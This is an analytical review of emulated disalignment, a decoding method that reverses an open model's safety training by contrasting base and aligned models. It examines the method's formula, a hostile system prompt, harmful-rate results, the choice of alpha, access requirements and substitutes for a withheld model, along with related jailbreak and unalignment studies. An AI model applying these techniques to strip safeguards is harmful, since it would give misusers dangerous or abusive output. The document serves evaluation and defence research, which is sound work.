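Even if the penalty works as well as it appears to, the reverse may not. Strengthening alignment pushes a response towards a refusal, usually one of a few stock phrases that the aligned model already makes likely. ED pushes away from those phrases, and there are far more ways to avoid refusing than to give a harmful answer.

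### What reversal should undo

Besides removing refusals, ED should undo much of what makes a chat model useful. Lin and colleagues report that base models given an instruction tend to repeat the question, make up further questions, add unrequested background, or answer in a disorganised way. Chat training makes these behaviours less likely, so subtracting the aligned model should make them more likely again, and potentially more common than in the base model. The reversed model should also lose the chat model's formatting habits and its tendency to cover a subject fully in one response.

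These losses can hinder the attacker. An attacker who wants harmful instructions needs a model that follows the request, stays on the subject and explains things clearly, and alignment training improves all three. If ED weakens these abilities more than it reduces refusals, the reversed model could be less useful to an attacker than the base model alone.

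## How much more harmful did the outputs become?

Zhou and colleagues tested ED on four matched pairs and counted the responses that automatic classifiers flagged as harmful. ED's average rate of flagged responses was 1.6 to 2.1 times that of the base model with the same hostile prompt. However, more than half of the increase came from harmless questions, and a flagged response may not help someone do harm.

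### How the experiment worked

Every model in the main experiment had about 7 billion parameters. The first pair was Llama-1 and Vicuna. The Llama-2 and Mistral pairs each consisted of a base model and its official chat version. In the fourth pair, the base model was Alpaca, which already followed instructions but had no safety training. The aligned model was Beaver, which other researchers made from Alpaca using reinforcement learning for safety.

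Zhou and colleagues took queries from three datasets: Anthropic's HH, ToxicChat (messages from real users to a chatbot) and a set that OpenAI built to evaluate content moderation. They randomly drew 200 queries labeled "safe" and 200 labeled "harmful" from each dataset. They generated responses of up to 256 tokens and repeated the procedure with five random seeds.

Two classifiers scored every response. OpenAI-Moderation was given only the response, while Llama-Guard was also given the query. Without the query, a calm answer to a dangerous question can look harmless, although an insult still looks bad.

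In this experiment, Zhou and colleagues used a system prompt (instructions placed ahead of the conversation) to tell ED's base model to act maliciously. ED's aligned model kept its usual prompt. For comparison, they also ran the base model and the aligned model each on its own with the malicious prompt. The prompted base model is the natural baseline because it is identical to ED with α set to zero.

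They chose one value of α for each pair by trial and error, using fewer than 50 harmful queries they had written themselves. They didn't use the test queries to make this choice, so the results probably don't overstate how well the method works. Better values of α might have produced higher rates of harmful outputs.

### The average increase

These are the harmful rates averaged over all three datasets, both kinds of query and both classifiers:

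| Pair | Prompted aligned model | Prompted base model | ED | ED relative to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 5.5% | 19.5% | 32.0% | 1.6 times |
| Llama-2 | 2.1% | 21.3% | 37.0% | 1.7 times |
| Mistral | 11.1% | 15.3% | 27.0% | 1.8 times |
| Alpaca | 9.0% | 27.4% | 57.6% | 2.1 times |

According to the paper's abstract, ED "doubles the harmfulness of pretrained models". This is true for the Alpaca pair, but in the other three pairs the rate rose by 64% to 76%, still a substantial increase for a method that needs no training.

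Much of the increase in harmful outputs from the aligned model to ED came from switching to the base model. With Llama-2, that switch raised the harmful rate by about 19 percentage points, and applying ED to the base model added another 16. Someone who compared ED only with the aligned model would attribute both increases to ED.

The experiment can't show why Alpaca's increase was larger. Alpaca already followed instructions, so its difference from Beaver should concern safety more than the differences in the other pairs do, and subtracting it should do less unintended damage. This may explain the larger increase, but Zhou and colleagues also used a larger α for Alpaca, and contrasting Alpaca with itself under a benign prompt alone raised its rate to 47.5%.

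### Harmless questions

The averages combine two kinds of query that ED affected very differently. For the Llama-2 pair, Llama-Guard flagged these shares of responses:

| Query set | Harmful queries, prompted base model | Harmful queries, ED | Safe queries, prompted base model | Safe queries, ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 44.7% | 60.2% | 5.3% | 23.5% |
| ToxicChat | 35.0% | 48.0% | 7.3% | 22.8% |
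| OpenAI moderation set | 37.7% | 51.7% | 13.8% | 40.0% |

The rate rose by 13 to 16 points on harmful queries and by 16 to 26 points on safe queries, where it started much lower.

The other pairs follow the same pattern. Averaged over the datasets and classifiers, ED multiplied the harmful rate by 1.3 to 1.5 on harmful queries and by 2.7 to 4.6 on safe ones. On harmful queries, even Alpaca's rate less than doubled, from 42% to 62%. Safe queries contributed more than half of the overall increase in every pair, and about two thirds for Alpaca.

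The theory behind ED predicts more harmful output only for harmful queries. Zhou and colleagues attribute the increase on safe queries to the hostile prompt, which leads ED to begin its response with a few hostile tokens even when the question is innocent. Both models then have to continue from those tokens, which in effect turns the safe query into a harmful one. From that point the aligned model presumably gives civil continuations a higher probability, so subtracting its predictions makes the response more hostile.

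A misuser may not want a model that answers ordinary questions with abuse. Someone seeking dangerous instructions gains nothing from it and may even be worse off, because a dangerous project also involves plenty of ordinary questions. The behaviour would suit someone who wanted to expose unsuspecting users to an abusive chatbot. It is less useful to someone who needs hateful text in bulk, since they can simply ask for it. For most kinds of misuse, then, only the results on harmful queries matter, and the increase there is closer to 40% than to 100%.

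### How much the hostile prompt contributed

ED instructed only the base model to be malicious, so the difference between the two models' predictions reflects their prompts as well as alignment training. Subtracting the aligned model's predictions therefore exaggerates the effect of that instruction along with the models' other differences. As a partial check, Zhou and colleagues contrasted each base model with itself under hostile and benign prompts. This alone raised the average harmful rate in all four pairs, though by less than ED did.

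Every ED run in the main experiment used the hostile prompt. The experiment therefore shows that ED makes a model with malicious instructions more harmful, but not how much more harmful reversing alignment would make a model without them.

The size of ED's advantage over the base model also depends heavily on how the base model is prompted. In a further test on three of the pairs, Zhou and colleagues added five examples of harmful questions and answers to the base model's prompt. The base model alone then reached about the same harmful rate as ED had without examples. Combining ED with the examples produced a higher rate than either did alone. The answers in the examples came from an earlier run of ED, however, so this baseline wasn't entirely independent of the method.

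### Where the classifiers disagree

ED had the highest harmful rate in 43 of 48 subsets. The subsets cover four model pairs, three datasets, two kinds of query and two classifiers. Both classifiers scored the same text, so there were 24 sets of responses, each scored twice.

All five exceptions are on harmful queries with OpenAI-Moderation as the scorer. Three are from ToxicChat, with the Llama-1, Alpaca and Mistral pairs, and two are from OpenAI's set. In one, ED nearly tied with the best alternative, at 35.6% against 36.6%. For Mistral, the aligned model with the hostile prompt did better than ED, at 22.7% against 17.6%. Mistral's chat model relies on its system prompt for part of its safety, so a hostile prompt removes some of that protection. With Llama-1, ED fell below the prompted base model on OpenAI's set, at 35.3% against 40.0%.

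Llama-Guard ranked ED first on all five of these sets of responses. The published figures fit two possible explanations. One is that Llama-Guard can recognise a plainly worded answer to a dangerous question, which OpenAI-Moderation may miss because it isn't given the question. The other is that the harmfulness of a query may influence Llama-Guard's verdict on a poor or irrelevant answer.

The two classifiers also flag very different shares of responses. On the harmful queries from Anthropic's dataset, OpenAI-Moderation flagged 17.7% of the Llama-2 base model's responses, while Llama-Guard flagged 44.7% of the same responses. That 27-point gap is larger than the effect of ED under either classifier. It is fairly certain that ED increases the rate of harmful responses, since the flagged rate usually rises under both classifiers, but the rate itself is uncertain.

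*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares automatic evaluators with human labels and reports their false positives separately because each one inflates the measured success of an attack. False positives are a particular worry with ED because it changes how the text reads. If a classifier tends to flag hostile or garbled answers that accomplish nothing, ED will look more successful than a base model that produces fewer of them.

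### Would the flagged responses help anyone?

A harmful rate counts an insult and a working set of instructions equally. Most of the sample responses in the ED paper are insults. In one, a user asks why turkey became the traditional food of Thanksgiving, and ED attacks Americans without answering the question. In another, the user asks about abandoned buildings, and the response soon turns to generalisations about race and violent crime. Both classifiers flagged both responses. Offensive text like this can do harm by itself, but neither response would help anyone carry out a crime.

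The question about abandoned buildings was one of the "harmful" queries. The paper's appendix prints five more from the same dataset, and only one asks how to do something. The other four are insults or invitations to express a prejudice. A high harmful rate on queries like these mostly shows that a model will say hateful things.

For practical instructions, the quality of the answers matters too. Suppose that half of the Llama-2 base model's flagged responses to Anthropic's harmful queries were useful, which would be about 22% of all its responses. ED's flagged share was 60.2%, so at least 37% of its flagged responses would need to be useful to match the base model. Below that share, ED would have a higher harmful rate but give an attacker less help.

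Research on other attacks suggests that such losses are common. StrongREJECT, a benchmark from 2024, was an early attempt to deal with "empty" jailbreaks, in which a model stops refusing but gives nothing useful. *Isolating LLM Alignment from Regex* (2026) summarises StrongREJECT as finding that methods that detect success by searching for certain phrases overstate how well attacks work, because bypassing safety training also degrades a model's general abilities. Zhou and colleagues used two classifiers, which are better than a search for phrases, but neither checks whether an answer is correct or complete.

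*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) sorted failed attacks by the reason they failed. The most common reason was an unhelpful response, meaning one that was empty, vague or ineffective. The attacks in that study disguise a request with a lot of irrelevant text, which distracts the model from the request. ED does not change the request, so it avoids this distraction.

*Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) tested two methods that remove safety training from a model's weights. The methods cut the refusal rates of instruction-tuned models by 74.4% and 62.3%, but the paper cautions that fewer refusals are necessary but not sufficient for harmful capability.

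Base models show, even without an attack, how different a "flagged" output can be from a "useful" one. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, included a control condition that put 179 clearly harmful requests to recent base models 115 times each. Qwen3 base models gave at least one substantially helpful answer to 92–98% of the requests, and Llama 3 base models to 70–95%. The odds of success on a single attempt are lower. When Struppek and colleagues divided the attempts into groups of five, the figures for the best group were 34–65% for Qwen3 and 17–54% for Llama 3.

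Two evaluators checked each answer, and an answer had to satisfy both. One only classifies responses as harmful or not. In the best group of five attempts, it flagged at least one response to 98% or 99% of the requests for every Llama 3 base model, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The other scores how much a response would help with the request. By that measure, the smallest model succeeded on 18% of the requests and the largest on 55%, a threefold difference in usefulness that isn't visible in the simple harmful rate.

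An attacker who has a recent base model can often get a helpful answer by asking it several times, so ED has to do better than that to be worth the trouble of running a second model.

### A test by other researchers

Chae, Jin and Kim (2025), in *From Threat to Tool*, ran ED on three newer pairs, using the original code and a single value of α. They wanted to generate harmful responses for safety training, and compared their own method with ED and other attacks. They evaluated the responses with StrongREJECT, the language model GPT-4o, and the two classifiers from the original experiment. The table gives simple averages over four sets of harmful requests. Each cell shows the figure for the aligned model with no attack, followed by the figure for ED.

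| Evaluator | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 0.6% → 54.0% | 19.0% → 31.3% | 2.3% → 35.5% |
| OpenAI-Moderation | 1.0% → 38.9% | 23.6% → 25.4% | 3.9% → 25.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 1.2% → 57.0% | 42.0% → 17.7% | 7.3% → 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 1.8% → 66.5% | 40.7% → 51.2% | 5.0% → 47.5% |

For Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, harmfulness increased greatly on all four evaluators, including StrongREJECT, which is designed to discount empty answers. So ED can produce responses that are harmful even by a stricter measure, and the original paper's results were not limited to four older model pairs.

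The results for Mistral, however, were mixed. ED raised the harm scores from Llama-Guard and GPT-4o on every set of requests, but it lowered the StrongREJECT score on every set, by more than half on average. The most likely explanation is that ED made the responses look more harmful but less useful. Mistral's chat model also complied with many of the requests before any attack, so ED had relatively little safety training to reverse and plenty of room to make the responses less helpful.

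Chae and colleagues did not test the base models on their own, so their figures can't show what ED adds to a base model. In the *SafeEvo* results described earlier, plain base versions of similar models complied with a third to a half of a different set of harmful requests. ED's figures are in much the same range, apart from the higher ones for Llama. The comparison is rough because the requests and evaluators were different, but it gives no reason to think that ED made a dramatic difference to these models.

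They also describe ED's text as poor. Their printed examples include an empty response, responses that break off mid-sentence, and one that has little to do with the request. They were promoting a rival method, so they had a reason to stress these faults, and a few chosen examples can't establish how common the faults are. But we would expect these faults from a method that subtracts a chat model's training, and they fit the drop in StrongREJECT's figures for Mistral.

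The attempt to use ED's responses for safety training supports the same conclusion. Zhou and colleagues had suggested this use, and Chae and colleagues tested it by training models to prefer a refusal to ED's response. They measured harmful rates with StrongREJECT. Alpaca's average rate fell from 37.1% to 10.5%, so ED's responses were good enough for it to learn from. Mistral's rose from 35.4% to 41.2%. Training with the rival method's examples instead cut Mistral's rate to 16.9%, which suggests that the problem was the quality of ED's examples, not the training procedure.

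These three newer pairs date from 2023 or 2024 and are well behind current models. The results may not carry over to current models, whose training is longer and more varied.

*Latent Fusion Jailbreak* (Xing, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average success rate of 68.1% on five chat models for "ED", one of the attacks it compares, but that figure can't count as evidence about emulated disalignment. The paper expands the name as "Emulated Decision", describes it as a way of constructing prompts, and allows it up to 20 queries to the target model for each request. Emulated disalignment doesn't construct prompts, and it needs a base model, which the paper's description of ED never mentions. The paper may have tested a different method or misdescribed this one.

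## Does stronger alignment make the reversed model more harmful?

In a controlled experiment by Zhou and colleagues, safer models generally became more harmful when reversed with emulated disalignment (ED). The exception was the strongest alignment they tried, where ED performed poorly and gave short replies. The general rise in harm follows almost directly from ED's formula, but the poor performance at the strongest alignment has several possible causes.

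### Stating the claim precisely

Zhou and colleagues express their idea in terms of the effort that developers put into safety. Their experiment varies something narrower, the alignment strength 1/β, where β is the weight on the KL penalty. A higher strength means a weaker penalty, so training moves the model further from its base. If r is the reward before any scaling, the ideal aligned model is

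aligned(y) ∝ base(y) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

and putting this into ED's formula gives

disaligned(y) ∝ base(y) · exp(−α · r(x, y) / β)

Alignment strength and α therefore affect the reversed model only through their product. As the product grows, the average reward of the reversed model's responses falls at a rate equal to the variance of those rewards. A variance can't be negative, so the average reward never rises. If the reward measures safety, the reversed model becomes more harmful.

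Suppose a base model refuses half the time and gives a harmful answer otherwise, and a refusal earns a reward of 1 and a harmful answer −1. At an alignment strength of 1, the aligned model refuses 88% of the time, and the reversed model, with α set to 1, gives the harmful answer 88% of the time. At a strength of 2, with the same α, both figures rise to 98%.

The claim is less alarming because, by the same algebra, an attacker can make up for weaker alignment by raising α. With the pair aligned at a strength of 1, setting α to 2 still produces the harmful answer 98% of the time. In the ideal theory, then, stronger alignment makes the reversed model more harmful only if α stays fixed. Stronger alignment may still help an attacker in practice, because real models' probabilities contain errors. In a weakly aligned pair, the effects of safety training are small, and a large α magnifies the errors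 along with those effects.

"Effort" could also mean better data and more careful labelling, which would make the reward a more accurate guide to what is harmful. This version of the claim is more worrying because no choice of α can make up for an inaccurate reward, but the experiment doesn't test it.

### An accidental reversal at OpenAI

Researchers at OpenAI once carried out direct disalignment by mistake. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that a code change reversed the sign of the reward while they were training a model to continue text in a positive tone. The KL penalty is usually part of the reward, so this error alone would have pushed the model away from natural language and probably produced incoherent text. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The two reversals of the penalty cancelled out, so training still kept the model close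 to natural language while optimizing for the lowest possible ratings.

The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit continuations very low scores, but the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

The accident shows that minimising a learned reward under a KL penalty can produce fluent, harmful text, the outcome that ED tries to imitate. The strict instruction about explicit text gave the reversed training a clear target, which suggests how safety work might help someone reverse it. But this was a single run, and nobody varied the strength of the training.

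### Seven strengths of alignment

To get models that differed only in how strongly they were aligned, Zhou and colleagues first fine-tuned a base model on both the preferred and the rejected responses in Anthropic's HH dataset. This model could already answer in the dataset's style, including giving harmful answers, so any later differences between the models should reflect people's preferences more than general chat skills. Most real pairs of base and aligned models are less closely matched.

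They then aligned the model on the same dataset with direct preference optimisation (DPO). As Rafailov and colleagues define it in the original DPO paper, training lowers

−log σ(β · [log-ratio of chosen response − log-ratio of rejected response])

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability, here the probability that a person would prefer the chosen response. To reach a probability of 88%, the gap between the two log-ratios must be 0.25 at a strength of 1/8 and 16 at a strength of 8. In the first case, training multiplies the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by about 1.3. In the second, it multiplies them by about nine million.

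The experiment compared three groups of models:

- seven aligned models, with strengths of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2, 4 and 8
- seven directly disaligned models at the same strengths but with the sign reversed, which in DPO amounts to swapping the chosen and rejected responses
- ED applied to each aligned model with α at 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2 and 4, which gives 35 combinations and needs no further training

All of them answered harmful queries from the HH dataset, and a reward model trained on HH scored the answers for safety.

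Over most of the range, reversing a safer aligned model produced more harmful responses, and setting α above 1 strengthened the effect. ED also produced more harmful responses than direct disalignment, even with α at 1. This surprised Zhou and colleagues, who had presented ED as an approximation to direct disalignment. With α at 1, the two methods have the same ideal solution, so their responses would have been equally harmful if both had reached it.

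ED may have beaten direct disalignment because the direct training worked poorly. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, show that a limited set of preference pairs leaves DPO with many equally good solutions, some of which favour responses that weren't in the data. In their toy problem, training on a single pair lowered the probability of both responses and moved much of it to responses outside the pair. A model trained on swapped pairs could likewise shift towards unlabelled responses, harmful or not. Another training method might have done better, so the result doesn't show that ED beats direct disalignment in general.

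The ranking reversed at the strongest alignment, where ED did much worse than direct disalignment. Raising α above 1 made it worse still. With an alignment strength of 8 and α at 1, the replies were too short to contain much harmful content. ED generally needed a smaller α, such as 1/4, to work on the safest models.

A strength of 8 isn't extreme. Zephyr-7B, the chat model in Liu and colleagues' fraud example, was trained using DPO with β at 0.1, a nominal strength of 10. The comparison is rough, because how far training moves a model also depends on the data and the length of training, and Zhou and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights in each model. But it is consistent with their results on openly published models, where ED usually worked best with α well below 1.

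### What the safety scores can show

The scores come from a reward model that started from the same base model as the aligned models and learned from the same dataset, HH. It measures how well responses match the preferences in HH, and ED pushes responses away from those preferences. A low score therefore shows that ED reversed what training had taught, but it is weaker evidence that a person would find the response dangerous. The reward model also learned from HH's comparisons of helpfulness, so it may give a low score to an answer that is merely useless.

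The experiment used one preference dataset and trained one aligned model at each strength. Zhou and colleagues report the variation across five sampling runs, which reflects randomness in the responses but not in training. Retraining the models might have given a different curve.

A separate test provides a rough check on models that other people trained. The Llama-1, Llama-2 and Alpaca families share a vocabulary, so Zhou and colleagues could combine each base model with each family's aligned model. They used the same α for every pair. The table gives the average harmful rates from the two classifiers.

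| Base model | Contrasted with Vicuna | Contrasted with Llama-2-chat | Contrasted with Beaver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 32.0% | 33.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama-2 | 41.3% | 42.2% | 31.8% |
| Alpaca | 42.8% | 46.2% | 47.0% |

In the main experiment, Llama-2-chat was the safest of these aligned models under a hostile prompt, followed by Vicuna and then Beaver. The first two rows follow that order, as the claim predicts, although Llama-2-chat leads Vicuna by only about a point. In the third row, Beaver comes first despite being the least safe. Of the three pairs, Beaver and its base model, Alpaca, have the difference most likely to be about safety. The reversed model's harmfulness may therefore depend as much on what share of the difference between the aligned and base models concerns safety as on how safe the aligned model is.

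### Over-amplification

Raising α also increases harm only up to a point. When Zhou and colleagues ran ED on openly published model pairs at a range of α values, the harmful rate typically rose and then fell. This pattern held with both classifiers and in Llama-2 pairs with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

In the paper's sample responses to one innocent question, the answer is hostile but fluent at a low α, repetitive at a higher one, and breaks down into rows of asterisks at the highest. The harmful rate then falls because the text is meaningless and a classifier is unlikely to flag it, as in the four-token example.

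Zhou and colleagues compare this with reward over-optimisation, a problem in ordinary alignment training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the range in which raising an imperfect stand-in for the reward, called a proxy, lowers the true reward. The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels for 100,000 pairs of responses, then optimised language models against the proxies. The score from the original reward model rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

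For reinforcement learning, the true score closely followed

true score = d · (a − b · ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks where ln d = a/b − 1. Zhou and colleagues don't fit a formula to ED's harmful rates, so the two results share a general shape rather than a measured law.

The problem seems similar. In ED, the proxy is the negated implicit reward, and the true score is harmfulness. In the ideal theory, the proxy keeps improving as α grows, but past some point the gain comes from meaningless text, like the stray symbol, rather than from more harmful answers.

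Gao and colleagues also found that proxies trained on more data gave higher true scores and less over-optimisation. This partly supports the version of the claim about better data. If careful safety work makes the log-ratio a more accurate measure of harm, an attacker might be able to apply ED more strongly before the text becomes incoherent. But a reward that scores good responses accurately can still be poor at distinguishing harmful answers from meaningless ones.

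The evidence on model size is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that the true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. With DPO, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that a model with 1 billion parameters over-optimised almost at once, while one with 6.9 billion was less prone to it. With ED, the fall occurred even in the 70-billion-parameter pair, so size alone doesn't prevent it.

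### Why the reversal failed at the strongest setting

Strength and α act through their product, so over-amplification may partly explain why ED failed at a strength of 8 but still worked with a small α. But direct disalignment aims at the same ideal solution as ED with α at 1 and did far better, so something must also have gone wrong in how ED approximates that solution.

Zhou and colleagues suspect that the token-by-token approximation is the cause, because they think a very harmful response requires adjustments across the whole text, which a rule for single tokens can't make. The algebra makes this plausible, since the term that ED leaves out grows as the two models' next-token predictions differ more, and they differ most when alignment is strongest.

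Some evidence points the other way. Liu and colleagues used the same kind of approximation to strengthen alignment. Their method with a weight of λ = 2 on the aligned model is equivalent to ED with α = 1 and the two models swapped. On a summarisation task, they raised λ as high as 10 and had another language model, PaLM 2, compare the summaries with those of models retrained at the matching strengths. The win rates of the two approaches stayed close, even in this extrapolated range. A token-by-token rule can therefore work well far beyond the two original models.

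ED's direction is probably harder, though. A strongly aligned model gives almost no probability to many harmful continuations that are likely under its base model, which makes the omitted term very large. It is less common for a base model to give almost no probability to continuations that are likely under the aligned model.

The replies may also be brief because alignment taught the model to write longer answers, and ED reverses this. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, also trained models on HH with DPO. The dataset's preferred responses are only slightly longer than its rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7, but the trained models' answers were about twice as long as those in the dataset, and stronger alignment made them even longer. If the aligned model has learned to delay the token that ends a response,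 subtracting its predictions makes that token more likely, so ED's responses end early.

Zhou and colleagues didn't test this, and the indirect evidence is unclear. The models in Park and colleagues' study answered general requests, whereas strongly aligned models may refuse harmful ones in a sentence or two. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also found that length accounts for a larger share of the variation in DPO's implicit reward when alignment is weak than when it is strong. Someone could separate the two explanations by sampling many complete responses from the base model and reweighting them with the exact formula for whole responses. If the reweighted responses were also short, the token-by-token rule wouldn't be the cause.

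### Do heavily aligned models revert faster?

Research on fine-tuning has produced a similar claim about further alignment. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe responses, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe responses scored better at first, but their scores fell faster after a small amount of unsafe data and ended up lower. The decline then levelled off. The same happened with positive and negative film reviews as training data.

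A higher starting score could explain the faster drop but not the worse final score. Ji and colleagues call the effect "rebound" and attribute it to dataset size. In their theory, which treats a language model as a program for compressing text, further training disturbs what a model learned from a small dataset much more than what it learned from a large one. Pretraining datasets are far larger than alignment datasets, so the model tends to return to its pretrained behaviour. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the softer one more. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes the effect as a restoring force that grows as alignment moves the model further from its pretrained state.

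Two further experiments fit the theory. In one, the initial drop was faster in larger Qwen models (from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters) and in TinyLlama models with more pretraining (from 2 trillion to 3 trillion tokens). In the other, Ji and colleagues saved models at successive points during fine-tuning and trained each one on responses from another. Training a later model towards an earlier one gave a lower loss than the opposite in all 27 comparisons, although some differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). The mathematical result depends on an assumption about how probability is spread over possible texts, which Ji and colleagues name as the theory's main limitation.

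These findings support the claim about ED only indirectly. Fine-tuning changes the aligned model's weights and requires unsafe examples. ED changes no weights, and since it already has the base model, it doesn't need the aligned model to revert. Rebound concerns how easily a model loses its alignment, while the claim about ED concerns how far past the base model someone can push the output. "More alignment" also means more training examples in the rebound experiments but a weaker KL penalty in the claim about ED. Still, Ji and colleagues' results make it less likely that developers can prevent reversal just by adding more of the same safety training, since the extra training didn't even protect the aligned model itself.

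## What access does the method need, and does withholding one model stop it?

Emulated disalignment (ED) needs the full output distributions of two models with the same vocabulary. If a developer withholds either the base model or its safety-trained version, an attacker can often find a partial substitute, but the attack is then less effective or takes more effort. Closed services are harder to attack this way because they show users little or none of a model's output distribution.

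### What the method requires

ED's formula uses both models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, so a token missing either probability gets no score. A short list of each model's most probable tokens is a poor replacement because it leaves out the tokens ED promotes most, to which the aligned model assigns very low probabilities.

The two models also need to share a vocabulary, as matched pairs normally do. If one model treats "unsafe" as a single token and the other splits it into "un" and "safe", their next-token probabilities don't refer to the same choices. Zhou and colleagues suggest that search methods designed for different vocabularies might help with other pairs, but they didn't test this.

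ED needs more computation and memory than ordinary generation because both models have to process the text for each new token. With two models of equal size, it needs roughly twice as much of each. At 16 bits per weight, a common precision, two 7-billion-parameter models take up about 28 gigabytes, and two 70-billion-parameter models about 280. The smaller pair fits on one large graphics processor, while the larger one needs several.

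The method doesn't change either model's weights or need to read them. A remote service that returned complete next-token distributions would be enough in principle, but in practice people get them by running open-weight models themselves. Zhou and colleagues point out that the attack is easy to spread because it requires no training, so anyone who already has both models needs only a short program.

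### Without an aligned model

The partial check described earlier comes close to the case where a developer publishes only the base model. In that check, Zhou and colleagues contrasted each base model with itself under hostile and benign prompts. They took the idea from context-aware decoding, which contrasts a model's predictions under different prompts.

A base model can replace an aligned one because its training data includes plenty of text by polite and cautious people, and a benign prompt makes the model more likely to produce similar text. Base models also refuse some harmful requests without any safety training.

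The table compares this base-only contrast with ED. The share of ED's gain is the base-only contrast's increase over the prompted base model, divided by ED's increase over the same model. The last three columns show averages over the harmful queries only.

| Pair | Base-only contrast, all queries | Share of ED's gain | Prompted base, harmful queries | Base-only contrast, harmful queries | ED, harmful queries |
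|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 26.4% | 55% | 31.7% | 39.1% | 42.6% |
| Llama-2 | 28.0% | 43% | 32.1% | 38.4% | 45.8% |
| Mistral | 16.9% | 14% | 27.1% | 29.9% | 38.1% |
| Alpaca | 47.5% | 67% | 42.0% | 59.0% | 62.2% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude from ED's lead that the aligned model is crucial. This seems right for Mistral, where the base-only contrast achieved little, but for the other three pairs that contrast produced between two fifths and two thirds of the gain without an aligned model. The aligned model matters even less on harmful queries, where it added only about three points for Llama-1 and Alpaca, and seven or eight for Llama-2 and Mistral. Much of its contribution was to make answers to innocent questions more hostile.

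The base-only contrast also had the highest harmful rate in four of the five subsets where ED did not come first. The largest gap was with Alpaca on the harmful queries from OpenAI's set, where OpenAI-Moderation flagged 76.8% of the base-only contrast's responses and 60.3% of ED's.

The result varied a lot between models. Alpaca had already learned to follow instructions, so changing the system prompt probably affects its behaviour more than it affects that of a pure text predictor. That would explain Alpaca's high share but not the gap between Llama-1 and Mistral, which were both ordinary base models.

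ED stayed ahead even when Zhou and colleagues added good examples of safe questions and answers to the benign prompt, so the aligned model contains some information that this kind of prompting couldn't draw out of the base model. The exact shares are less certain, because calculating them assumes that the effects of the prompts and of alignment simply add together.

An attacker may also be able to get an aligned model from someone other than the base model's developer. Meta developed Llama-1, for example, but other researchers fine-tuned it to make Vicuna. A developer who releases a base model has little control over whether someone later releases an aligned version.

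### With a substitute for one of the models

The aligned model doesn't have to be fine-tuned from the base model it is paired with. The mixed pairs described in the previous section, from the Llama-1, Llama-2 and Alpaca families, all had higher average harmful rates than the prompted base model alone, and several did about as well as matched pairs. The Llama-1 base model did slightly better with Llama-2's chat model than with Vicuna, which was fine-tuned from it.

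This is somewhat surprising, because Meta pretrained Llama-1 and Llama-2 separately, so the Llama-1 base model and the Llama-2 chat model differ in pretraining as well as alignment. The pretraining differences evidently did little to weaken the attack. Perhaps the Llama-1 and Llama-2 base models make similar enough predictions that alignment still accounts for most of the difference.

Some substitutes worked much less well. With Beaver as the aligned model, Llama-1 gained only 5 points over its prompted baseline, compared with 12.5 with Vicuna. The Beaver pair's average rose from 22.8% to 34.8% when scored by Llama-Guard but fell from 16.2% to 14.6% when scored by OpenAI-Moderation.

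All three families are closely related, since Alpaca is a fine-tuned Llama-1, and the comparison did not include Mistral. The experiment also used the hostile prompt throughout, and the base-only results show that a difference in prompts can produce much of the gain by itself. The experiment therefore shows that withholding the exact matching model may not help if a closely related one is public, but it doesn't show that any two models with the same vocabulary would work.

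A developer might instead publish a small base model and its matching chat model, but keep its largest base model private. In *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used small models to steer the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat models. With an ordinary small base model, the attack succeeded on 39.8% and 35.7% of the harmful requests in a benchmark called AdvBench, compared with over 99% when the small model had been fine-tuned to be harmful. The ordinary pair is the closer comparison with ED, and by that measure a large chat model is still seriously, but not completely, vulnerable when its base model is kept private.

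### Without a base model

Some developers publish only the aligned model. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) names no base version of either.

Within two weeks, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, released a modified version of the smaller model that behaves much like a base model. According to VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base* (2025), Morris first tried prompting, which didn't work. He then reasoned that if most of the pretrained knowledge was still in the weights, a small change might restore the original behaviour. He fine-tuned the model on about 20,000 ordinary web documents, which took four days on eight high-end processors. He trained about 60 million parameters,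 or 0.3% of the total, according to the model's Hugging Face page, *gpt-oss-20b-base*.

The resulting model continues text instead of answering it. In one of Morris's examples, the prompt is a question about the capital of France, and the model continues with a list of other quiz questions. VentureBeat also reports that the model gives some instructions the original model would refuse to give, and that it reproduced passages word for word from three of the six books Morris tried.

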